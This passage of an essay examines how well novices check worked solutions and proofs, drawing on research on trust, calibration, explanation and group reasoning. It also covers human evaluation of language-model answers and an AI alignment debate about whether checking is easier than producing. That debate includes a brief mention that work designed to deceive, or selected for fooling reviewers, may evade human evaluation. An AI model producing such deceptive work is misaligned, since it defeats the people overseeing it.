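The students' comments suggest why Littlewood's name did not help. Of the 36 who commented on his picture, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians. Some said they had been taught this, so they may have been following their lecturers' authority rather than Littlewood's. Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2015), in *Mathematics majors’ perceptions of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs*, likewise found that most mathematics majors would not allow a proof to rely on how a graph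 looks.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that readers first judge the argument itself, and that the author's name influences them only if they are still unsure. Most participants had few doubts about the textbook proof, so they had little reason to rely on the name. This explanation would make novices especially open to influence, since they are often unsure. That prediction is plausible, but these experiments did not test it, because everyone in them had studied mathematics at university.

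### When trust and examples are reasonable

Harel and Sowder wanted teaching to suppress reliance on authority and bring students' reasoning closer to mathematicians'. Weber and colleagues object that mathematicians rely on authority too. In a survey of 118 mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because an academic journal had published it, and 83% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof because they trusted its author. Some proofs run to thousands of pages or belong to fields the reader doesn't know, so checking everything would leave little time for other work.

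Mathematicians were more divided about refereeing, where the reader's job is to check the proof. Of 54 who had refereed, 39% agreed that trust in an author often made them very confident in a proof they were refereeing, and 41% disagreed.

Mathematicians also use examples to check individual steps. The eight mathematicians in Weber's study were unsure about a step 77 times while judging proofs. They wrote a small proof of the step in 15 of these cases, and in 19 they tried examples, often only one or two. This can be sensible for someone who knows which example would expose a problem, but a novice who copies the habit may pick examples that wouldn't expose it.

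How strongly examples support a claim depends on the claim. In a 2013 experiment by Weber, 97 mathematicians read that a sequence never contains a perfect square. Some were told that a computer had found no squares in the first 10,000 terms, and they rated this evidence 16 out of 100 on average. Others were told that the first 10,000 terms alternately left remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 4, and they gave an average rating of 44. A perfect square always leaves 0 or 1, so the pattern would rule out squares if it continued. Most numbers aren't square, so a long run without squares is unremarkable, but 10,000 alternating remainders are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

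Weber and colleagues use this distinction to criticise a popular classroom warning against examples. Teachers ask whether 1141n² + 1 is ever a perfect square when n is a positive whole number. It isn't for any n up to 10²⁵, but it is for some larger ones. However, squares are rare among large numbers. Even if they turned up here as often as among other numbers of the same size, someone who tested the first million values of n would have about a four in five chance of finding none.

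Novices cannot safely rely on this distinction, though. The formula n² + n + 41 gives 40 primes in a row, which cannot plausibly be luck, since only about one in seven numbers near 1,600 is prime. There is a reason for the run, but it does not extend to n = 40. A reader has to know something about why a pattern holds to judge how far it is likely to continue.

Trusting a source is easier to defend than accepting examples as proof, because a novice may know how reliable a textbook is without knowing the subject. Errors are rare in most textbooks, so a novice who accepts everything can be more accurate than one who checks. Errors may be much more common in a classmate's homework, or in an AI's answers on a topic where the novice doesn't know how often the AI is wrong.

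Weber and colleagues argue that, because teachers and textbooks are usually right, the main drawback of relying only on authorities is that students miss chances to understand the mathematics. This is a fair defence of students who are learning established results. It doesn't help a teacher who has to mark a pupil's proof, because the pupil has no record of reliability and the teacher usually knows already that the conclusion is true.

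## How sure are novices when they accept a wrong solution?

A novice who accepts a flawed solution may be certain it is right or may have serious doubts. If novices tend to be less sure of the flawed solutions they accept than of the sound ones, they can ask someone else to check the ones they doubt. Their confidence doesn't help anyone decide what to recheck if they are equally sure of both.

### Calibration and discrimination

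Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each accept the same ten solutions, six correct and four flawed, and say how likely each is to be right.

| Reader | Confidence in each sound solution | Confidence in each flawed solution | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
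| Ben | 90% | 65% | 80% | 32 points |
| Cleo | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Ana and Ben are both overconfident by 20 points, because their confidence averages 80% and only 60% of the solutions are right. Cleo is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are no more useful than Ana's for finding the four flawed solutions. Ben rated those four at 65% and the others at 90%, so a reader could find all four from his ratings.

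The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the percentage of solutions that are correct, calculated over groups of solutions with similar confidence and weighted by group size. Ben's six solutions at 90% are all correct (a gap of 10 points) and his four at 65% are all wrong (a gap of 65), so his error is (6 × 10 + 4 × 65) ÷ 10 = 32. His calibration is the worst of the three, but his confidence is the most useful because it is higher for every correct solution than for any wrong one.

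Ben has discrimination, which means he is less sure when he is wrong. A common measure of it is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sound solution gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen flawed one, with ties counting as half. Ben's AUC is 1, while Ana and Cleo score 0.5, the same as guessing. In practice, too, calibration and discrimination don't always go together. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between them for many of the confidence scores that researchers take from language models.

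### Confident readers who missed a contradiction

A 1982 experiment by Glenberg and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well readers discriminate. The experiment asked 94 psychology students to search for contradictions in three short texts, on the Black Death, inflation, and politics in the media. Two of the texts ended with a contradiction. For each text, the students wrote down any sentences that conflicted, then rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 4. Here are the combined results for the contradictory texts.

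| Rating of own understanding | Found the contradiction | Missed it | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (3 or 4) | 97 | 45 | 68% |
| Low (1 or 2) | 25 | 21 | 54% |

Students who felt they had understood a text were somewhat more likely to have found its contradiction, but they still missed it about a third of the time. The ratings may understate how well students could discriminate, because a student who finds a contradiction might reasonably say the text is hard to understand.

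The wording of the contradiction made a large difference. One text described erratic changes in public opinion. In one version, the last sentence tried to explain "this stability", as if the text had already described it. In the other, the last sentence introduced stability as a new conclusion. In three-paragraph texts, students missed the contradiction and still felt confident 23% of the time with the first kind of wording and 51% with the second. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers compare a reference to something earlier with what they remember, but simply add a new conclusion to it. If so, errors in worked solutions may be especially easy to miss, because most of the lines are presented as new conclusions.

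Glenberg and colleagues propose that students who missed a contradiction still felt confident because people assume by default that they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption takes little effort and is often reasonable. But readers notice a bad step in a solution only if they know enough to see that it is bad, so finding no problems is weaker evidence that the solution is correct when the reader is a novice than when the reader is an expert.

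### Following a line and knowing that it is justified

A solution can be very easy to follow and still be wrong:

1. A coat costs £100, and the shop raises the price by 20%, to £120.
2. The shop then takes 20% off.
3. The two changes cancel out, so the coat costs £100 again.

The second 20% is 20% of £120, or £24, so the coat costs £96. Most people can follow step 3 at once, since they can see what the author did and might have done the same. But to know whether the step is justified, they have to ask whether equal percentages always cancel. The correct calculation, 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 96, may well take longer to follow, so readers who judge a solution by how easy it is to follow can accept the wrong one.

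One explanation is that people replace a hard question with an easier one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may do this with devices, confusing knowing how to operate something with knowing how its parts make it work. A reader of the coat solution might similarly answer "can I see what the author did?" instead of "does this have to be true?" The feeling of understanding would be the same either way. According to the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), there is growing evidence that people often infer such feelings rather than read them directly from what they know.

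Students can also misjudge what helps them understand. Roy and colleagues studied e-Proofs, which show a proof on screen with spoken commentary and highlight the part being discussed. Students liked them and said they helped. But in an experiment, 21 students who studied an e-Proof did about as well on an immediate test as 28 who studied the same proof on paper. Two weeks later, the e-Proof group's scores had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the paper group. The proof was sound, so this is evidence about learning, not about catching errors.

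### Asking people to explain

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

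The difference between mechanisms and procedures could matter for worked solutions, because a novice may correctly feel able to repeat the steps but wrongly conclude that they know why the steps work. Rozenblit and Keil did not test this with worked solutions.

Later experiments suggest that the drop in confidence is small and not very specific to the device people explain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 327 people rate their understanding of six devices. About half then explained one device, while the others copied out a description of a bedroom. Ratings for the explained device fell by 0.36 points on the seven-point scale, and ratings for the other five devices fell by 0.44. In the copying group, ratings fell by 0.19. So some of the drop comes from rating the same things twice, and failing to explain one device apparently makes people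 less sure about others too.

That general loss of confidence would improve the calibration of someone who is overconfident about everything, as Ana is, but it wouldn't help her tell flawed solutions from sound ones. For that, trying to explain a solution would have to lower her confidence more when the solution is flawed. This could happen, because someone who tries to explain why the two price changes cancel may discover that they don't, but the experiments with devices didn't measure it.

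### How sure are readers of proofs?

Inglis and Alcock asked their students and mathematicians to rate how certain they were after every verdict, from 0 ("a total guess") to 4 ("completely certain"). Their 2012 paper gives no results for these ratings, so it doesn't show whether the students were guessing or certain the 28 times they accepted clearly flawed arguments.

Selden and Selden's interviews provide a cruder measure of confidence, because the eight students could say that they were unsure. At first reading, they were unsure about the sound proof in three of eight cases (38%) and about the flawed arguments in six of 24 (25%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the students doubted the flawed arguments more often than the sound one. Roy and colleagues also cite research in which undergraduates were willing to judge a proof quickly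 without being fully confident that they understood it.

### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning published a study in which people took tests of skills such as logic and grammar, then estimated how they compared with others. The lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice that they lack it. The argument fits a child who thinks 0.25 is larger than 0.7 and so has no reason to doubt a solution that makes the same mistake.

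Statistical critics argue that much of the pattern would appear even if unskilled people had no special blindness to their own errors. Part of their case is that most people consider themselves better than average. Suppose that everyone who takes a test, whatever their skill, guesses that they did better than 65% of the others:

| Quarter of the group, by score | Average true percentile | Guess | Error |
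|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second lowest | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Second highest | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

The lowest scorers overestimate themselves by far the most, and the highest scorers underestimate themselves, even though everyone in the group has the same level of insight.

The critics also point to regression to the mean. A test score depends partly on luck, so the lowest quarter includes some people of moderate skill who had a bad day. If they estimate their usual ability correctly, they will look overconfident when researchers compare the estimate with that day's score. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* accepts that regression accounts for some of the effect but notes that the amount is debated.

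These two objections have different consequences for someone who relies on a weak checker. Overestimates that come from regression are not real overconfidence. But if weak checkers overrate themselves only because everybody ranks themselves at 65, they still overrate themselves by a lot. A person's estimate of their overall rank is a single number, so resolving this dispute would not show whether people are less sure about the particular solutions they misjudge.

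### Knowing which subjects are hard

People seem to know something about where they are likely to fail. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields and rate their confidence that they could verify inferences based on each text. Confidence predicted performance well across the two fields, but within a field it was a weaker predictor for students who had taken more courses in that field.

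Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987), in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, offer the likely explanation that readers base their confidence on how familiar they are with the general subject rather than on what they understood from the particular text. A physics student would then correctly expect to do worse on music theory, but would feel about equally sure of every physics text. By the same reasoning, a historian is probably right to be less confident about calculus solutions than about percentages, but probably can't tell which of two calculus solutions deserves more confidence.

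In the same paper, Glenberg and colleagues improved readers' calibration by giving them a pretest, which let them see how much they knew. Answering questions about a text presumably gives readers a better basis for judging what they know than their familiarity with the subject does.

### Confidence in an AI's answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were trivia, and others came from a multiple-choice test that ranges from school subjects to professional knowledge. Most participants were not experts in these subjects.

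The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these numbers.

| Model and questions | AUC, people's confidence | AUC, model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

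Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones, so the explanations apparently conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not clearly better at this than the rest (0.60 against 0.58 when judging GPT-3.5's answers).

People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. A participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The models are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. The discrimination result is harder to dismiss, because a person who generally overrates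 a model can still doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did get better at this when the model's wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched its actual confidence. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which one is right.

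An AUC of 0.59 means that a novice's confidence in a solution is weak evidence that it is right. Suppose that 20% of the solutions a novice reads are wrong, and that the novice tells right from wrong as well as the people in the first experiment did. If confidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong solutions, discarding the half the novice is least sure of would cut the share of wrong solutions only from 20% to about 16%. With an AUC of 0.75, it would fall to about 9%. Novices may do better with a full worked solution than with a short explanation, since it gives them more to check, but the students Glenberg and colleagues tested often felt confident after missing contradictions even though they had the whole text in front of them.

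## Is checking a solution easier than producing one?

Someone who doesn't know how to solve x³ + x = 130 can still confirm that x = 5 works, because 125 + 5 = 130. Examples like this motivate the popular claim that judging a proposed solution to a problem takes less time or skill than finding one. Even if that is true, checking could still be too hard for a novice. The claim also doesn't specify whether the checker receives only an answer or all the steps as well.

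### Quick to check, slow to find

Suppose the task is to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. A person who tries the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, however the solver found the factors. The solver may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

The gap between checking factors and finding them grows with the size of the numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

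Computer scientists place a yes-or-no question in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a mechanical test can confirm quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) For example, "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 100?" has the certificate 83, and the test is to divide 8,051 by 83. For Sudoku, an example in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the certificate is the completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

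NP gives only limited support to the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one, because it includes only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. The definition doesn't guarantee that "no" answers are quick to check. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a puzzle has none. Similarly, checking that x = 3 solves x² = 3x doesn't rule out other solutions.

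Producing a solution is sometimes easier than checking it. Anyone with a computer can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. A reader who sees only the result, perhaps 2,000 digits long, has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the reader is also given the two primes, checking is easy. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends partly on what information comes with it.

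### When the certificate has gaps

The steps of a worked solution are meant to serve as a certificate, but most solutions leave out warrants, so the reader has to produce part of the argument by supplying them. No mechanical test can then determine whether the reader has supplied the right warrants or whether the author was entitled to omit them. The mathematicians Weber studied, for example, disagreed about the gap argument even though they all knew how to fill the gap.

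The more steps an author leaves out of a solution, the closer checking it comes to solving the problem. If a solution consists of the answer and the words "this clearly follows", a reader has to work out all the reasoning to check it. At the other extreme, an author can write out every step in a formal language for a computer to check, but people rarely receive solutions in that form.

If readers have to construct parts of an argument to check it, good solvers should tend to be good checkers. Consistent with this, Neuhaus-Eckhardt and colleagues found a close relation between constructing and validating proofs. Something similar seems to hold for language models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how well models produce answers that people would prefer and how well they judge such answers.

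A correlation between students' scores on validating proofs and constructing them doesn't show which task is easier. If every student scored 30 points lower on construction than on validation, the two scores would still correlate perfectly. Comparing the scores directly doesn't help much either, because a student who guesses at random will get about half of the accept-or-reject verdicts right but won't produce a proof.

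### When one member of a group is right

Group problem-solving allows a better comparison, because one member may find the answer and leave the others to judge it. In 1986, Laughlin and Ellis set out conditions for this to work. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who solves it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

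When a mathematical problem meets these conditions, one member with the correct answer is usually enough for the group to adopt it, which psychologists call "truth wins". This is less likely to happen when the question is about the meaning of a rare word. The member who knows the word can't prove what it means, so the others might reasonably wait for a second member to agree.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether people recognise good arguments on paper. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people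 answer that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

Participants gave an answer, then read an earlier participant's argument for a different one. The table shows how many changed their minds.

| Experiment | Began wrong, read a sound argument | Began right, read an unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Three short puzzles | 18 of 40 switched | 0 of 35 switched |
| Linda problem | 65 of 166 switched | 0 of 19 switched |
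| Linda problem, arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 switched | 0 of 20 switched |

In the main experiment with the Linda problem, far more people could recognise the solution than could find it. Only 19 of the 185 people in the analysis (10%) solved it alone. Another 62 adopted the right answer after reading the argument and could then justify it, which brings the total to 44%. The printed arguments gave no sign of how sure their authors were, so these people weren't just deferring to a confident author.

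Even so, more than half of those who began with the wrong answer kept it after reading a correct two-line argument. The column of zeros includes only people who had already solved the problem, so it doesn't show that people who can't solve a problem can reject a bad solution to it, which is the novice's task. A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing this. Participants read a sound argument for the right answer and an unsound one for the wrong answer. Of the 50 who had begun with the wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one and 29 kept the wrong one.

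Discussion worked better than reading. When 98 Swiss students tackled the Linda problem, first alone and then in groups of three to five, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had solved it beforehand, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of these, a lone member persuaded others who all agreed on the same wrong answer. (Trouche and colleagues left out a twelfth group, which argued that widowers may count as neither married nor unmarried.)

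Some of these students may have gone along with the answer without fully understanding it. Of the 55 who ended up with the right answer in their groups, 31 could later solve two similar problems alone.

### When truth doesn't win

Trouche and colleagues also gave arithmetic problems to 151 French ten- and eleven-year-olds. On two of the problems, the correct answer won in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody had found it. It won in only eight of 13 groups on this one:

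*A collector buys a stamp for €60 and sells it for €70. He buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he made?*

The collector has spent €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. But many people reason that he gains €10, loses €10 by paying €80 for a stamp he had sold for €70, and then gains another €10, for a total of €10. This argument counts a loss between the two deals, although he made €10 on each. The pupils who got €20 did so for sound reasons, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they couldn't explain what was wrong with the other argument. A person can therefore have a correct solution and still be unable to find the flaw in an incorrect one.

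Pairs can also choose a confident partner's wrong answer over a correct one. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs still did so, though in some of these the other partner may have been wrong too.

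A group of novices may also lack the knowledge that Laughlin and Ellis's first condition requires. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, 13-year-olds gave worse answers after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns). Trouche and colleagues reply that this doesn't show people are bad at judging arguments, because the pupils had presumably never met the concept. That is a fair defence of human reasoning, but it gives no reason to rely on a novice's verdict, since a novice may also lack the necessary concepts, as a historian checking calculus might.

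Discussion has an advantage over reading a written solution alone, because other people can disagree with a novice and answer back. In Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when group members want the same outcome but disagree about something.

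### An easy check that people fail

One of the three short puzzles in Trouche and colleagues' first experiment is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more.

Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes one addition and one subtraction. Yet Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick found in 2023 that many people upheld their wrong answer even when simple arithmetic contradicted it. *Now here’s a tour de force for ya* (2024) quotes their summary of the research, which covered 59 studies with 72,310 participants.

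*New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports one comparison in which 13% of people solved the problem without help and 23% solved it after a warning that many people miss it. Other warnings changed the success rate by between −9 and +17 percentage points. The hint "10 cents is not the answer" raised it by roughly 16 to 23 points, but many people still failed. Meyer and Frederick call people who correct themselves after this hint "careless" and those who don't "hopeless".

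When the researchers then named the correct answer and asked people to consider whether it might be right, 31% gave it as their answer. When they told people it was the answer and asked them to enter it, 77% did. Some of the other 23% were probably not reading, since this was a web survey and they only had to copy a number. Inattention may also explain part of the other results.

That explanation can't easily account for another experiment, which CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. Another group had to work out the prices from the bat-and-ball problem, and most of them arrived at the same two prices. Three-quarters of those who did then argued that the prices differed by $100. Almost everyone could do the subtraction,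 but having produced the wrong answer seems to have stopped many people from doing it correctly.

Meyer and Frederick think people check only whether an answer is roughly right, so they accept a difference of 90 cents as close enough to a dollar. When Meyer and Frederick reduced the difference between the two prices, the share of people who solved the problem rose from 14% to 57%. If the bat costs only 30 cents more than the ball, for example, subtracting 30 cents from $1.10 puts the ball at 80 cents and leaves 30 cents for the bat. Even a rough check catches this error, because the bat should cost more than the ball.

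These people were checking their own answers, so a novice who reads somebody else's solution might do better, as the group that received the prices did. But the novice also has to follow the author's reasoning, and someone who reads "$1.10 − $1.00 = $0.10, so the ball costs 10 cents" may become attached to the answer much as if they had produced it. Neither set of experiments tested this, because Trouche and colleagues never showed the unsound argument on its own to people who had not yet answered.

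### The same dispute in AI alignment

Whether checking is easier than producing matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. In December 2022 Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended a plan to have AI systems do much of this research while people evaluate the results. One reason he gave, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, is that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields.

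John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes this optimism in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post about the views of fellow researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house have needless flaws that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. In *Preregistration*, he describes a top-rated air conditioner that cools the room but draws hot air into the house from outside. Owners feel the cool air and don't blame the machine for the heat elsewhere in the house.

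The two sides rely on different kinds of example.

| Whose example | What people have to judge | What the judgment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | A solution to a problem in NP | A mechanical test |
| Leike | Who is winning a football match | The score |
| Leike | Which of two smartphones is better | Using them, or reading reviews |
| Leike | Whether a conference should accept a paper | Reviewers' opinions |
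| Wentworth | Whether an air conditioner is any good | An effect in other rooms |
| Wentworth | Whether a fridge is the best choice | The buyer's own long-term values |
| Wentworth | Whether a biology paper's result is right | Facts that the paper may not contain |
| Wentworth | Whether a contractor's code is secure | Holes that nobody has pointed out |

In most of Leike's examples, the judge can tell how good the work is from something outside it, such as a score or a phone that runs out of battery, while in Wentworth's the judge has to know what to look for.

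Academic papers are the hardest of Leike's cases, and the most like worked solutions. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike finds this impressive because a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. But if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still have agreed about 63% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers found the errors, because both committees can miss the same ones.

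Wentworth's examples count against the claim that checking is reliable enough for people to hand over work they don't understand. They don't refute the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing, since somebody who overlooks a fault in a fridge can still judge fridges far more easily than build one. A novice who has to decide whether to trust a solution needs checking to be reliable, not just easier than producing.

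Even the weaker claim also fails in some cases. Leike mentions signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and suggests that rewriting a program could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a more ordinary reason: people who produce something can use methods they understand, while people who check it have to follow whatever methods the author used. For example, a pupil might solve an equation by trial and error but be unable to follow a classmate's algebra.

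Leike also accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. A reply to one of his earlier posts, *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, argues that if developers select research for looking promising to human reviewers, they will also select research that fools them. The same could happen with solutions from a model rewarded in training for persuading people.

Judging a criticism is often much easier than finding a flaw. Most of Sommerhoff and colleagues' students accepted the argument that adds up coefficients, but anyone shown a counterexample to its rule can confirm in seconds that the rule is false. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, on a task that wasn't hard for them. But a lack of criticism doesn't show a novice that a solution is right, since it may contain a mistake nobody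 has found.

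## Which instructions and habits help novices find errors?

Novices who read a solution alone have to find its errors themselves, so teachers and researchers have tried to change how they read. Most of their trials measured whether students understood proofs or solved problems better afterwards. Fewer measured whether students caught more errors, and fewer still measured whether they did so without rejecting more correct work.

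### Explaining each line

In self-explanation training, students learn to stop after each line, identify its main idea, and explain it using earlier lines or things they already know. They also learn to ask themselves a question whenever a line seems to contradict what they understand. Researchers at Loughborough University developed a version for proofs, with a booklet that the university says takes a typical student about 20 minutes to work through.

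The training warns against two easier habits, paraphrasing (repeating a line in different words) and monitoring (remarking "OK, I understand" without giving a reason). The table applies the technique to two lines adapted from a proof in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*. The theorem is that a positive whole number n is even if and only if 3n² + 8 is even, and both lines come from the part about odd n.

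| Line | Paraphrase | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2j + 1 for some whole number j | "n is twice something, plus one." | "The proof has dealt with even n. Now it has to show that an odd n never gives an even result. Every odd number has this form, so this covers them all." |
| 3n² + 8 = 3(4j² + 4j + 1) + 8 = 2(6j² + 6j + 5) + 1 | "This rewrites 3n² + 8 using j." | "Squaring 2j + 1 gives 4j² + 4j + 1. Three times that plus 8 is 12j² + 12j + 11, which is odd, as the proof needs." |

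The paper's appendix prints 4a instead of 4j in the second line. Anyone who works out the square will find this error, which a reader who paraphrases could easily miss.

In the first of three experiments, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to receive the training or read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. They all then read a proof about prime numbers, commented on it line by line, and took a comprehension test with the proof still in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The trained students also gave nearly twice as many explanations that relied on a definition, theorem or idea the proof did not state (6.0 against 3.2).

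The benefit was smaller in an ordinary lecture, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes on either the training booklet or a booklet about time management. The trained group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a test about a different proof 20 days later.

An eye-tracking experiment with 28 students suggests how the training works. Trained students moved between lines more often, as mathematicians do, but did not spend significantly longer on the proof. Their fixations were also longer (301 milliseconds against 276), which Hodds, Alcock and Inglis interpret as deeper engagement. That interpretation is less secure, because students had longer fixations on formulae than mathematicians did in Inglis and Alcock's earlier experiment.

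The students in these experiments answered questions about proofs that were meant to be sound, such as why a proof begins by assuming that the theorem is false, so the experiments did not test error detection. There is some reason to expect the training to help students find errors too, since Neuhaus-Eckhardt and colleagues found that comprehending and validating proofs were best described as a single skill. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis also think that students may miss errors mainly because they don't read thoroughly, and their results are consistent with this.

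But a reader looking for the reason behind each line may invent one for a line that is wrong, as when a child says that 0.25 is more than 0.7 "because 25 is more than 7". The training did not significantly reduce the number of false explanations students gave. To find out whether the training improves checking, researchers would have to give trained and untrained readers a mixture of sound and flawed proofs.

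Everyone in the three experiments was taking a mathematics degree. But younger and less knowledgeable readers can also benefit from explaining things to themselves, at least when the aim is to learn. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis describe a 1994 study in which eighth-grade pupils who were trained to do this learned more from a text on the circulatory system than pupils who read it twice.

### Asking whether a step follows

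In the argument "17 is odd, so 17 is prime," both statements are true, so checking each one separately will reveal no error. A reader who also asks whether the second follows from the first may think of 9, which is odd but not prime. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis cite a 2010 study in which Weber found that mathematics majors missed errors partly because they checked whether statements were correct but not the principles used to deduce them.

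When a teacher asks whether step 4 follows from step 3, the student no longer has to notice that the step needs a warrant, but still has to work out the warrant and judge it. Such questions may be one reason Selden and Selden's eight students improved during their interviews.

Such a question can also be a hint. If teachers ask it only about incorrect steps, students will learn that the question signals an error, and they will be no better at finding errors when nobody asks. A fair test would also ask the question about correct steps and count how often students wrongly reject them.

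Trials of prompts in mathematics lessons have had mixed results, and they too measured learning. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis describe a 2002 study in which high-achieving ninth-grade pupils read a geometry booklet. Pupils who had heard examples of self-explanation and had prompts in their booklets later solved more problems, especially ones that needed several theorems. But in a 2009 study, prompts gave no extra benefit to children who were also being taught the underlying concept. Perhaps the lessons had already taught the children what the prompts would have led them to work out. Novices who have had no such lesson may be unable to answer the prompts.

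### Reading the theorem before the proof

Some students judge a proof without reading the theorem. To avoid this, they could first write down what the theorem assumes and concludes, then compare this with the proof's first and last lines. This requires interpreting the theorem correctly, which many of Selden and Selden's students could not do.

The University of Oxford's *Studying independently*, a set of advice for mathematics students, lists further questions to ask. One is where the proof uses each assumption. Take the claim that if p is a prime number greater than 3, then p² − 1 is a multiple of 24, and this argument for it:

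1. p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers.
2. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8.
3. Their product is p² − 1, so p² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

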